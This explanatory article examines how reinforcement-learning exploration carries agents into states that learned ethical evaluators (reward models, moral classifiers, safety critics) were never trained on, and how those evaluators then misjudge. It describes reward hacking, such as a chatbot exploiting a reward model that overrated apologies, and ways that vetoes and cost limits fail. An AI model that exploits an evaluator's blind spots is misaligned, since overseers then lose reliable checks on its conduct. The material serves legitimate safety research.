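# When exploration takes an AI agent beyond what its ethical evaluator was trained on

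## Agents, exploration and learned ethical evaluators

Some AI systems learn by acting, receiving a score and adjusting their behaviour to raise the score. Designers who want such a system to act ethically as well as effectively often add a second model that scores its conduct, and they train that model on human judgements about a limited set of situations. As the system tries new actions, some of them lead to situations outside that set, where the second model's scores may be little better than guesses. This can happen even when the system is not looking for mistakes in the scoring.

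*Border Zone* is a spy thriller by Infocom, a leading maker of text adventures in the 1980s, in which the player reads descriptions and types short commands. In one scene, the player is fleeing a pursuer through a crowd and reaches a street vendor's cart piled with soda and snacks. The command "topple cart" sends hundreds of cans rolling and knocks down dozens of people, but it doesn't change the game's score. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated the source code of 25 Infocom games for moral content, and they marked this command as harm to others, at the second of three degrees. They also attached a classifier to a game-playing agent to steer it away from immoral commands. The classifier's only input is the command with "I" before it and a full stop after it, which in this case is "I topple cart."

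That classifier was trained on ETHICS, a dataset of everyday scenarios from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). About 10,000 of its commonsense examples are one or two sentences long, and another 11,000 are longer posts from Reddit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reproduces a typical short example, "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat," which is very different from spies wrecking food carts.

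Part of the trouble is missing context. In *Ballyhoo*, another of the games, "get glasses" is an attempt to steal from a blind guard, but the classifier receives only "I get glasses." More training sentences would not fix that, because the guard isn't in the input. Unfamiliarity is a separate problem. Even a classifier that received the full scene would have to score it based on examples about neighbours and dogs. Training it on more judgements of scenes like this one would help with that.

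### The agent and how it explores

The standard description of such an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. As Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the agent learns a policy that maximises the expected *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

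$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps cuts its weight to about a third. (Strictly, a text-game agent never has the full state, only the text on the screen. People often say "state" for both.)

*Exploration* means taking actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes it as something every autonomous learner sometimes has to do, but also as a hazard, because the agent does not yet understand the consequences. One common method is to pick a random action occasionally. Another is to assume that untried actions are good until experience shows otherwise. Neither is designed to avoid danger, and a bad plan followed consistently over many steps can do more damage than scattered random actions.

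The Infocom agent explores in a milder way. A language model proposes candidate commands, and the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of each command's return. It then samples a command with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If two commands have estimates of 2 and 1, the agent picks the one with the lower estimate about 27% of the time. This calculation doesn't consider whether the moral classifier was trained on anything like the resulting scene.

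### Three kinds of evaluator

An *evaluator* is any model or rule that scores how acceptable an agent's states or actions are. The *evaluator's data* are the states, actions and judgements it was trained on. A state that is rare in those data or absent from them is *unfamiliar*, or *out-of-distribution*. Researchers use three main kinds of learned evaluator, which differ in their inputs and outputs.

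A **reward model** takes in a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer to a prompt or a short stretch of a robot's movement, and outputs a single number that the agent then learns to increase. People find it hard to assign such numbers directly but fairly easy to say which of two things they prefer, so the training data are comparisons. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$ is

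$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all pairs, with $y^+$ the answer that the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. A pair that the model ranks correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to this sum; ranked the wrong way round by the same margin, it adds about 3.05.

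For an agent that acts over time, the rewards for each step in a segment of behaviour are added up before the comparison. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training loop. The current policy produces behaviour, and a person (simulated in the paper's experiments) compares pairs of segments. The reward model is trained to fit those answers, the policy trains on the new rewards, and the cycle repeats.

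The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so a reward model can rank two answers without implying that either is acceptable. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training chatbots, addresses this by fitting two models to human comparisons, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Each response in the harm data is also labelled safe or unsafe, and training pushes the costs of safe and unsafe responses to opposite sides of a fixed reference point.

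A **moral classifier** takes a description of an action or situation and outputs a label, or a probability for one. It is trained by ordinary supervised learning on labelled text. For the short ETHICS examples, crowdworkers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the team discarded those with low agreement. Delphi, the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), was trained on far more data, 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on everyday situations. More recent classifiers can take more of the scene as input. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained theirs on scenes from text games. The input includes both the scenario and the proposed action, and there is a separate output for each kind of wrong, such as deception, stealing or killing.

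A **safety critic** looks ahead. It takes in a state and an action and outputs an estimate of the chance, or the cost, of harm later on. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, start from a simple signal $I(s)$, which is 1 if the state is a failure (the robot has fallen, the hand has dropped the cube) and 0 otherwise. Their critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

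with $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action. A failed state scores 1. Any other state inherits a discounted share of the risk in whatever follows, so with a discount of 0.9 an action that makes a fall certain two steps later scores 0.81. To gather the data, the robot first practises in a setting where failures do no harm. A fall is easy to detect, which is why robotics is a comfortable home for safety critics. A critic for lying or theft would need something, probably a person or a moral classifier, to supply $I(s)$.

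Srinivasan and colleagues prove that policies constrained by their critic stay under the chosen level of risk throughout later training. The proof assumes, among other things, that the practice data cover every state and action the agent later meets. Exploration can break that assumption, and they leave out-of-distribution inputs to future work.

### Where the evaluator enters

How much damage a wrong score does depends on what the designer has connected it to.

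The most direct way to connect an evaluator to an agent is through the *reward*. The designer can train the agent to raise the evaluator's score itself, as with a reward model, or subtract a penalty for bad conduct from the task's own reward. Hendrycks and colleagues used a penalty in the Infocom games, taking half a point off the reward for each action flagged as immoral. A score given after the action can in principle take account of what happened, including the people lying among the soda cans, but it comes too late to prevent that harm.

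A *veto* acts beforehand. For most of their experiments the same team lowered the estimated value of a command whenever its immorality score $f(a)$ passed a threshold $\tau$:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[f(a) > \tau\big]$$

The last factor is 1 when the score is over the threshold and 0 when it isn't. Because the agent samples in proportion to $e^{Q}$, a penalty of 10 cuts a command's odds against an unflagged one by a factor of about 22,000, which is effectively a ban. Safety critics can also rule out actions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) checks each proposed action against a limit on its estimated failure probability, and deliberately overestimates that probability. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the limit changed an agent's route in a navigation task with lava pits on both sides of a narrow bridge. An agent with a limit of 5% took the long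 way round, while one with a limit of 20% went straight between the pits. Mujtaba and colleagues use a softer method, applied only after training has finished, which takes a weighted average of the agent's action probabilities and those that their classifiers favour.

The third option is a *cost limit*. The agent maximises reward while its expected cost stays below a ceiling $\tau$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the version for chatbots as

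$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where $c$ is the learned cost and the middle term penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The limit applies to an average. Ninety-nine responses that cost nothing and one that costs 50 average out at 0.5, comfortably under a ceiling of 1. (Some later methods demand more than a good average, for instance a guarantee that holds with high probability.) The other weak point is the estimate of the cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies estimates of future cost that are too low as a key reason why agents break their limits during training. A policy can look as if it is within budget because the evaluator has mispriced what it does.

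### Missing data and divided judgement

If an evaluator gives a 50% chance that people would call an action wrong, it could have reached that number in two quite different ways, which need different responses.

*Epistemic* uncertainty arises when the evaluator has seen too few relevant examples, and more examples would resolve it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is in the judgements themselves, because people label carelessly or disagree with each other. Asking another thousand people would measure their disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

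A standard formula separates the two. Train several evaluators on the same task, let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of any one of them, and let $Y$ be the label (1 for wrong, 0 for acceptable) of an input $X$. Then

$$\text{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X;\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}[Y \mid X;\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

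If one evaluator puts the chance of "wrong" at 90% and another at 10%, the average is 50% and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic. If both put it at 50%, the average and total variance are the same, but all of the variance is aleatoric. The average alone does not distinguish these cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using the spread among several trained value estimates for the epistemic part and the spread among human annotators for the aleatoric part. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) deliberately creates aleatoric uncertainty by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some training pairs, and epistemic uncertainty by presenting out-of-distribution samples.

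*RewardUQ* points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes a single fixed reward function behind everyone's choices and treats all disagreement as random noise. This is a strong assumption, because the model then can't distinguish two groups with opposed values from one undecided group.

With moral classifiers, the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate, because dataset builders tend to remove contentious cases. The Reddit posts in ETHICS had to reach at least 95% agreement among voters, and Mujtaba and colleagues dropped game scenes on which the annotators reached no consensus. So when a contested question comes up, people disagree about it and the evaluator has had no examples of people disagreeing. This may partly explain the weak results Hendrycks and colleagues got when they tested whether their ETHICS classifiers were less certain about some 1,000 disputed scenarios than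 about clear ones. On a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%, their three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%.

### Drift and exploitation

An agent can end up in states that its evaluator scores wrongly by two routes.

*Drift* occurs when an agent reaches unfamiliar states as a by-product of exploring or learning, with no pressure toward the evaluator's errors. McKinney and colleagues built a small world of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, with reward for staying in the inner room. The agent whose behaviour supplied the comparisons mostly stayed there, so the reward model's data include little about the outer room. A new agent that begins with random moves will eventually go through the doorway, and it would do so just as often if the scores in the outer room were too low as if they were too high. Wibowo and colleagues make the general point that a learned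 policy can enter regions its data cover poorly even when the environment hasn't changed, as happens here.

*Exploitation* of the evaluator is behaviour selected because the evaluator wrongly scores it highly. Most writers call this reward hacking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines as optimisation driving a policy toward high predicted reward without correspondingly high true value. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The chatbot training on it apologised more and more until the training run collapsed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploits aimed at the evaluator as cases where the policy recognises that it can manipulate the evaluator. That may be true of some capable systems, but the definition doesn't require it. The apologies can be explained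 without it, since any training method that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent would produce them.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the error were reversed. If the reward model had scored apologies too low, the chatbot would have stopped apologising, but the new agent's first random steps would still have taken it through the doorway. Training can turn drift into exploitation, though. Neural-network reward models sometimes give spuriously high scores in places like that outer room. If a random step earns one of these scores, the next update makes that step more likely, and from then on the agent returns because of the error.

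## How exploration takes an agent outside the evaluator's data

In McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, random moves are enough to take a new agent outside the reward model's data. Other exploration methods do this in different ways, and some reward the agent for getting there.

### Random actions

The simplest method is to choose the action that currently looks best most of the time and a completely random one with some small probability. The random choice takes no account of what the agent or its evaluator has met before, so it doesn't aim at unfamiliar states. It reaches them through repetition. If the probability is 5% per step, the chance of at least one random action in 100 steps is

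$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

or 99.4%, and the average number is five.

Most random actions have little effect. A robot turns slightly the wrong way and then turns back. But a few can't be undone: a door locks behind the agent, or an email goes out. After that every later state may be new, even if the agent never acts randomly again. Suppose that such a one-way door is always within reach and that one random action in ten leads through it. The chance of crossing is then 0.5% per step and 39% over 100 steps. After $t$ steps the agent is still on the near side with probability $0.995^t$, so the average share of its time on the far side is

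$$1 - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.995^{t} \approx 0.215$$

This agent acts randomly on 5% of its steps and spends more than 20% of its time somewhere new. Getting further into an environment also matters in the Infocom games, where Hendrycks and colleagues found that agents met 240% more distinct moral situations when they started later in the story.

Language models also explore mainly by chance. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, most of their exploration comes from randomly sampling tokens, the words and word fragments that make up their text. A "temperature" setting controls how even the sampling is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, call this passive exploration. It strays less from the model's usual behaviour than picking actions uniformly at random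 would, because tokens with a high probability under the model are still picked more often. But each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single unusual choice ("delete" where the model would usually write "read") can change everything after it.

### Entropy bonuses

Training tends to make a policy more certain of its favourite actions, and a policy that is nearly certain hardly explores. An entropy bonus counteracts this by adding a term to the reward that is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. *XRPO* (2025), a training method for language models, gives the entropy of the choice of the next token as

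$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. With four options, an even split has an entropy of 1.39. A policy that puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17.

For a single choice between actions with estimated values $Q$, the best policy under a bonus of weight $\alpha$ picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. The Infocom agent's sampling rule is the case $\alpha = 1$. If two commands are valued at 2 and 1, this rule picks the lower-valued one 27% of the time. Doubling the weight raises that to 38%, and halving the weight lowers it to 12%.

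The entropy bonus does not depend on where the agent has been. An agent can earn the full bonus by moving randomly around a room it already knows well, so *Count Counts* (2025) classes entropy methods as undirected exploration. More randomness at each step also does not necessarily produce more varied results. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that some language models' token choices became more uncertain on average during training while their final answers became more alike. Like random actions, an entropy bonus makes unfamiliar states more likely by giving the agent more opportunities to reach them by chance.

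### Bonuses for novelty

A count-based bonus pays the agent for visiting states that it has rarely visited. In one common form, which Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse, the bonus after $N(s)$ earlier visits is

$$r_{\text{novelty}}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)+1}}$$

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. As the bonus for familiar states shrinks, unvisited states become relatively more attractive, and the agent gradually explores whatever it can reach. The bonus directly pushes the agent toward states that are unfamiliar to it, but not necessarily to the evaluator.

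The evaluator's data may cover quite different states from those the agent has visited. At the start of training, nearly everything is new to the agent, including situations that the evaluator can judge well. Once the agent has exhausted the bonus for those situations, the remaining bonus lies in other states, and if the evaluator's data cover a small part of a large world, most of those states are outside the data. The bonus also fades with repeated visits, regardless of what the evaluator was trained on. By the hundredth visit, the agent earns little for returning to a state, even though the evaluator's data may still contain no human judgement about it.

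Plain counts stop working when states hardly ever repeat. Two long chatbot answers almost never match word for word, so nearly every answer looks new. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes simple counting as unsuited to such large decision spaces. A *pseudo-count*, which Viteri and colleagues use, can get around this. A predictive model estimates the probability of an observation, is trained on it once more, and estimates again. A large jump in the estimate suggests that the observation was rare.

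*Random network distillation* is another way. It uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into an arbitrary list of numbers, $f^{\star}(s)$. The second, $f_\theta$, trains on the states that the agent visits and learns to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is its error:

$$r_{\text{novelty}}(s) = \lVert f^{\star}(s) - f_\theta(s) \rVert$$

The numbers are arbitrary, but the second network tends to match them only on states similar to those it has trained on. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the bonus as high for novel states and falling as this network learns. A state that resembles earlier ones therefore tends to earn a lower bonus, even if it isn't an exact repeat. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) adapted the method to language models by feeding both networks the model's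 internal activations, averaged over a whole solution, instead of a state.

Novelty bonuses can also draw an agent toward noise. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm and a display, where the agent must choose between two permanent modes at the start. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows, so there is nothing to learn from it. Yet for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection. Two rewards for unpredictable observations have the same result. The proof covers ideal policies, and a real learner might behave differently. Still, it shows that a strong push toward novelty doesn't necessarily lead an agent to the situations where a moral mistake would matter, because the agent might spend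 the whole run watching a screen.

(Designers can also pay a bonus where several evaluators disagree, mainly as a way of finding states that need new human judgements.)

### The coverage ratio

How much any of this matters depends on where the agent ends up spending its time. For runs of $T$ steps, the *visited-state distribution* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

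which is the average share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$. (A discounted version gives more weight to early steps.) Let $\rho(s)$ be the share of the evaluator's data that comes from the same state. The *coverage ratio* is the largest factor by which the agent visits some state more often than the data contain it:

$$C = \max_{s:\, d_\pi(s) > 0} \frac{d_\pi(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

$C$ is 1 if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the agent ever visits a state missing from the data. An agent that explores wildly can still have a $C$ of 1 if the evaluator's data came from the same exploration.

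The ratio puts a limit on how bad the evaluator's judgements can be on the agent's states. Let $e(s)$ be the probability that the evaluator misjudges state $s$. Its expected error on the states that the agent visits is

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,e(s) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\frac{d_\pi(s)}{\rho(s)}\,e(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s \rho(s)\,e(s)$$

The first step multiplies and divides by $\rho(s)$. The second replaces every ratio with the largest one, which can only increase the sum because $e(s)$ is never negative. The last sum is the expected error on the evaluator's own data, so the expected error the agent encounters is at most $C$ times as large. The derivation requires $C$ to be finite.

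Suppose an evaluator errs on 2% of its data, and half of those errors are in one region, hospital scenes, which makes up 1% of the data. The evaluator misjudges every hospital scene but only about 1% of the rest. On a held-out test (examples from the same source that the designers kept out of training), it would score about 98%.

An explorer now spends 40% of its time in hospitals and the other 60% elsewhere, spread within each part as the data are. The error rate it meets is

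$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 0.0101 \approx 0.406$$

or about 41%, twenty times what the test showed. The largest ratio is $0.40 / 0.01 = 40$, so the bound is $40 \times 2\% = 80\%$. It is about twice the true figure because it allows for a worse case, in which the rest of the errors also lie somewhere that the agent visits 40 times too often.

If the data contain no hospital scenes, $C$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the explorer's error rate. Suppose the evaluator still has a 1% error rate everywhere else. It scores 99% on the held-out test whether it would judge every hospital scene correctly or every one wrongly, so the explorer's error rate could be anything from 0.6% to 41%. A bigger test set from the same source would not narrow that range, because it wouldn't contain any hospital scenes either.

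An evaluator can still be right when the ratio is infinite. People can often judge unfamiliar scenes, and a learned evaluator may sometimes do so too. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a less strict measure. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and compare how much those features vary under two policies. Their coverage is the smallest $C$ for which the variation under the second policy is at most $C$ times the variation under the first, in every direction of feature space. It never exceeds the largest ratio of probabilities and may be far smaller, since an unseen response can be a new mixture of familiar features.

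This helps only if the features contain everything the true judgement depends on. Kim and colleagues assume this, which is reasonable for a theorem about learning preferences but harder to defend for ethics. In the *Ballyhoo* scene, a classifier with no feature for the blind guard could have training data that covers "I get glasses" very well and still miss the theft.

Small differences between policies also multiply over a run. In an unchanged environment, the formula that Wibowo and colleagues give for comparing whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions, written $\tau$) reduces to

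$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the new policy is only 5% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 actions in a sequence, it produces that sequence about 130 times as often. The probability ratios between the two policies are therefore much larger for an evaluator that scores complete trajectories than for one that scores single steps.

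### How far language models move in training

Reward models for chatbots commonly learn from answers that the starting model produced, so the trained model's distance from that starting point is a rough guide to $C$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio above over the new policy's own trajectories:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

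An average can't exceed the maximum, so the coverage ratio over trajectories is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Reinforcement learning moves the model even without an exploration bonus. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. Despite a penalty on KL divergence, the agent ended up roughly 4 to 15 nats per trajectory from its starting model. That implies a coverage ratio of at least 55 at the low end and more than 3 million at the high end. These ratios are less alarming than they look, because they come from average shifts of only 0.03 to 0.08 nats per token over long texts, and many of those shifts may be changes of wording that wouldn't matter to a sensible evaluator.

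Zhai and colleagues also report that 83.9% of the trained agent's sequences of search queries did not appear in the starting model's 64 attempts at the same question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting model produced about 40 different sequences in 64 attempts. A second batch of attempts from the starting model would also have contained many new sequences, and the comparison did not include such a batch as a control.

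Other results suggest that training without a bonus keeps a model fairly close to its original behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs favours those with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Wu and colleagues compared six trained models with their starting models on questions whose answers can be checked, often allowing thousands of attempts. Questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had.

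But a model's behaviour can change a lot without the model doing anything it couldn't do before. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, Wu and colleagues' trained model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% before training. The starting model could already produce correct answers, since both it and the trained model solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 attempts. But the trained model produces them eight times as often, so $C$ is at least 8 on this task. Behaviour that was rare in the evaluator's data and is now routine creates the same kind of problem as the hospital scenes.

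### What exploration bonuses add

Some methods for training from human preferences build an exploration bonus into the reward model itself. Chen and colleagues explain that designers fit the reward model to the recorded preferences while also pushing up the value of the best policy available under it. The recorded preferences constrain the rewards of familiar answers, so the added push is meant to overestimate the rewards of uncertain answers and draw the model being trained toward them. People then label these new answers. The same optimism would be hazardous with an evaluator that never received those labels.

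Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that this formulation has no effect on the policy when training also includes the usual KL penalty. The reward model can satisfy the bonus by adding the same amount to every reward, which changes neither its predicted preferences nor the best policy. Earlier methods worked in practice because they used approximations that departed from the theory. The paper's replacement bonus does shift the model toward answers that were unlikely under the starting model, but the share of distinct four-word sequences in its answers barely changed, from 84.2% without the bonus to between 84.2% and 84.5% with it.

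Stronger bonuses without a KL penalty have a much larger effect. Punjwani and Goldblum trained models on mathematics problems, using random network distillation to reward unusual solutions. They gave the bonus only when the final answer was correct, because a model that could get it for any answer generated "novel garbage". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, their smallest model gave an average of 8.9 different answers per problem over repeated attempts before training, and 23.6 after training with the strongest bonus.

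Each AIME problem has a single correct answer, so at least 22 of those answers were wrong. The bonus never rewarded a wrong answer, but training still produced more kinds of them. Rewarding variety among the answers a checker accepts can evidently increase variety among those it rejects. The size of the effect is uncertain. With the bonus at a quarter of that strength, one model gave 12.6 different answers after 200 training steps, while another trained on the same reward gave 9.4 after 300. Punjwani and Goldblum also measured diversity rather than KL divergence, so their figures don't convert into a coverage ratio.

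The bonus also changed behaviour outside mathematics. When Punjwani and Goldblum added it directly to the final model's reward, scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions fell slightly below those of the starting model. They instead give the bonus to a separate "explorer" model and train the final model on the explorer's correct solutions. This works well in mathematics, because a program can check even the strangest solution and a failed attempt hurts nobody. But an explorer with access to someone's email would do its damage during training, and a learned moral evaluator would have to filter the behaviour it was least prepared to judge.

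Methods differ in which attempts they reward for exploration. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model itself assigns low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward so that the model doesn't sacrifice quality for novelty. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) does the opposite of Punjwani and Goldblum and gives its bonus only to incorrect attempts, to concentrate exploration on hard problems. If the task were ethical conduct and a learned evaluator checked it, that rule would reward novelty only in conduct the evaluator rated as unethical.

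For agents that act over many steps, recent methods reward new situations as well as new text. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) rewards an agent only for behaviour that its own history doesn't cover, and *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises returning to states it has already observed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trains agents to explore before they start a task and scores them on how many important states and objects they discover. These goals are sensible for an agent that has to navigate unfamiliar software, but they also come close to rewarding it for leaving the part of the environment that the evaluator's training data covers.

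It is still unclear how much further such bonuses take an agent than ordinary training does. Zhai and colleagues tested a bonus equal to a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Their agent earned it by retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. A hardware conflict stopped the run after 700 of 1,000 steps. By then, the agent could solve one more of the 100 hardest questions, on net, than the starting model could, compared with four more for the agent that completed training without the bonus. They report no KL figure for the interrupted run.

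## What a learned evaluator outputs in unfamiliar states

An evaluator still produces a score for inputs unlike its training data. The moral classifier used in the Infocom games outputs a probability for "I topple cart." just as it does for a more familiar sentence about a neighbour's dog, and the two numbers look equally trustworthy.

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. In a *false approval*, it rates unacceptable conduct as acceptable, so it triggers no veto or penalty and the harm goes ahead. In a *false alarm*, it rates acceptable conduct as unacceptable. This does little harm if the agent has other good options, but a lot if the blocked action was calling an ambulance. Which error the evaluator makes in unfamiliar states depends on how it extrapolates.

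### Many functions fit the same judgements

Training adjusts an evaluator $f$ until its outputs match the human judgements on some inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Let $h$ be any function that is zero on all of those inputs. Then

$$f(x_i) + h(x_i) = f(x_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

so $f + h$ fits the judgements exactly as well as $f$ does, whatever $h$ does elsewhere. This is why an evaluator whose data contain no hospital scenes could be right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

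The network's architecture, starting weights and optimisation method make training more likely to settle on some functions than others, which is why networks often do well on examples they haven't trained on. But these tendencies come from engineering choices, not from anyone's view of right and wrong.

### Growing confidence

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of this type divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input (plus a constant). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what follows. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it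 never leaves, and from then on the gap between the scores for two labels grows steadily with $\alpha$. For an evaluator with two labels, the probability of "wrong" is then

$$\sigma(\alpha m + b)$$

where $m$ and $b$ are constants for that region. With $m = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, the probability is 73% at $\alpha = 2$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$. If $m$ is negative, the evaluator becomes just as certain that the action is acceptable. The data contain nothing from that far out to get the sign of $m$ right, so this pattern can produce false approvals and false alarms, both with near-total confidence. A rule such as "ask a person when confidence is below 90%" would catch neither.

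The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness and text comes from a fixed vocabulary, so for most real evaluators the theorem suggests a risk of overconfidence but doesn't establish it. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary images. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of object and animal averaged 95% confidence on new photographs of those ten kinds. It still averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer is wrong, and 83% on random noise.

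Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered its confidence to 10% on noise, the minimum with ten labels, and to 33% on house numbers, but confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of object. These photographs are probably the closest parallel to an unfamiliar moral scene, which resembles the training data in form but differs in content. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra label that dominates far from the training data. In an ethical evaluator, this label could mean "no verdict". The guarantee applies only far from the training data, so it does not cover unfamiliar scenes that resemble that data.

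### Falling back on the average answer

Confidence did drop in those experiments, from 95% to around 80%. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that such drops are part of a wider pattern. As inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often move toward one constant answer, which is close to the best answer it could give without looking at the input at all:

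$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the training labels and $L$ is the loss that training minimises. The pattern held across eight datasets, mostly of images but including Amazon reviews. Kang and colleagues traced it to the later layers of the network, where unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals. The output then depends mostly on terms that don't vary with the input, which add up to roughly $c^{*}$. The pattern has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. The output also doesn't always get all the way to $c^{*}$. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, confidence stayed above the 10% that a complete return to the average would have produced.

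For a moral classifier trained with the usual loss, $c^{*}$ is the share of training examples labelled "wrong". If the threshold for flagging an action is 50%, the classifier approves actions by default in unfamiliar states when that share is 30% and flags them when it is 70%. The paired scenarios in ETHICS would put the default output near 50%, where small differences in wording could determine whether an action is flagged.

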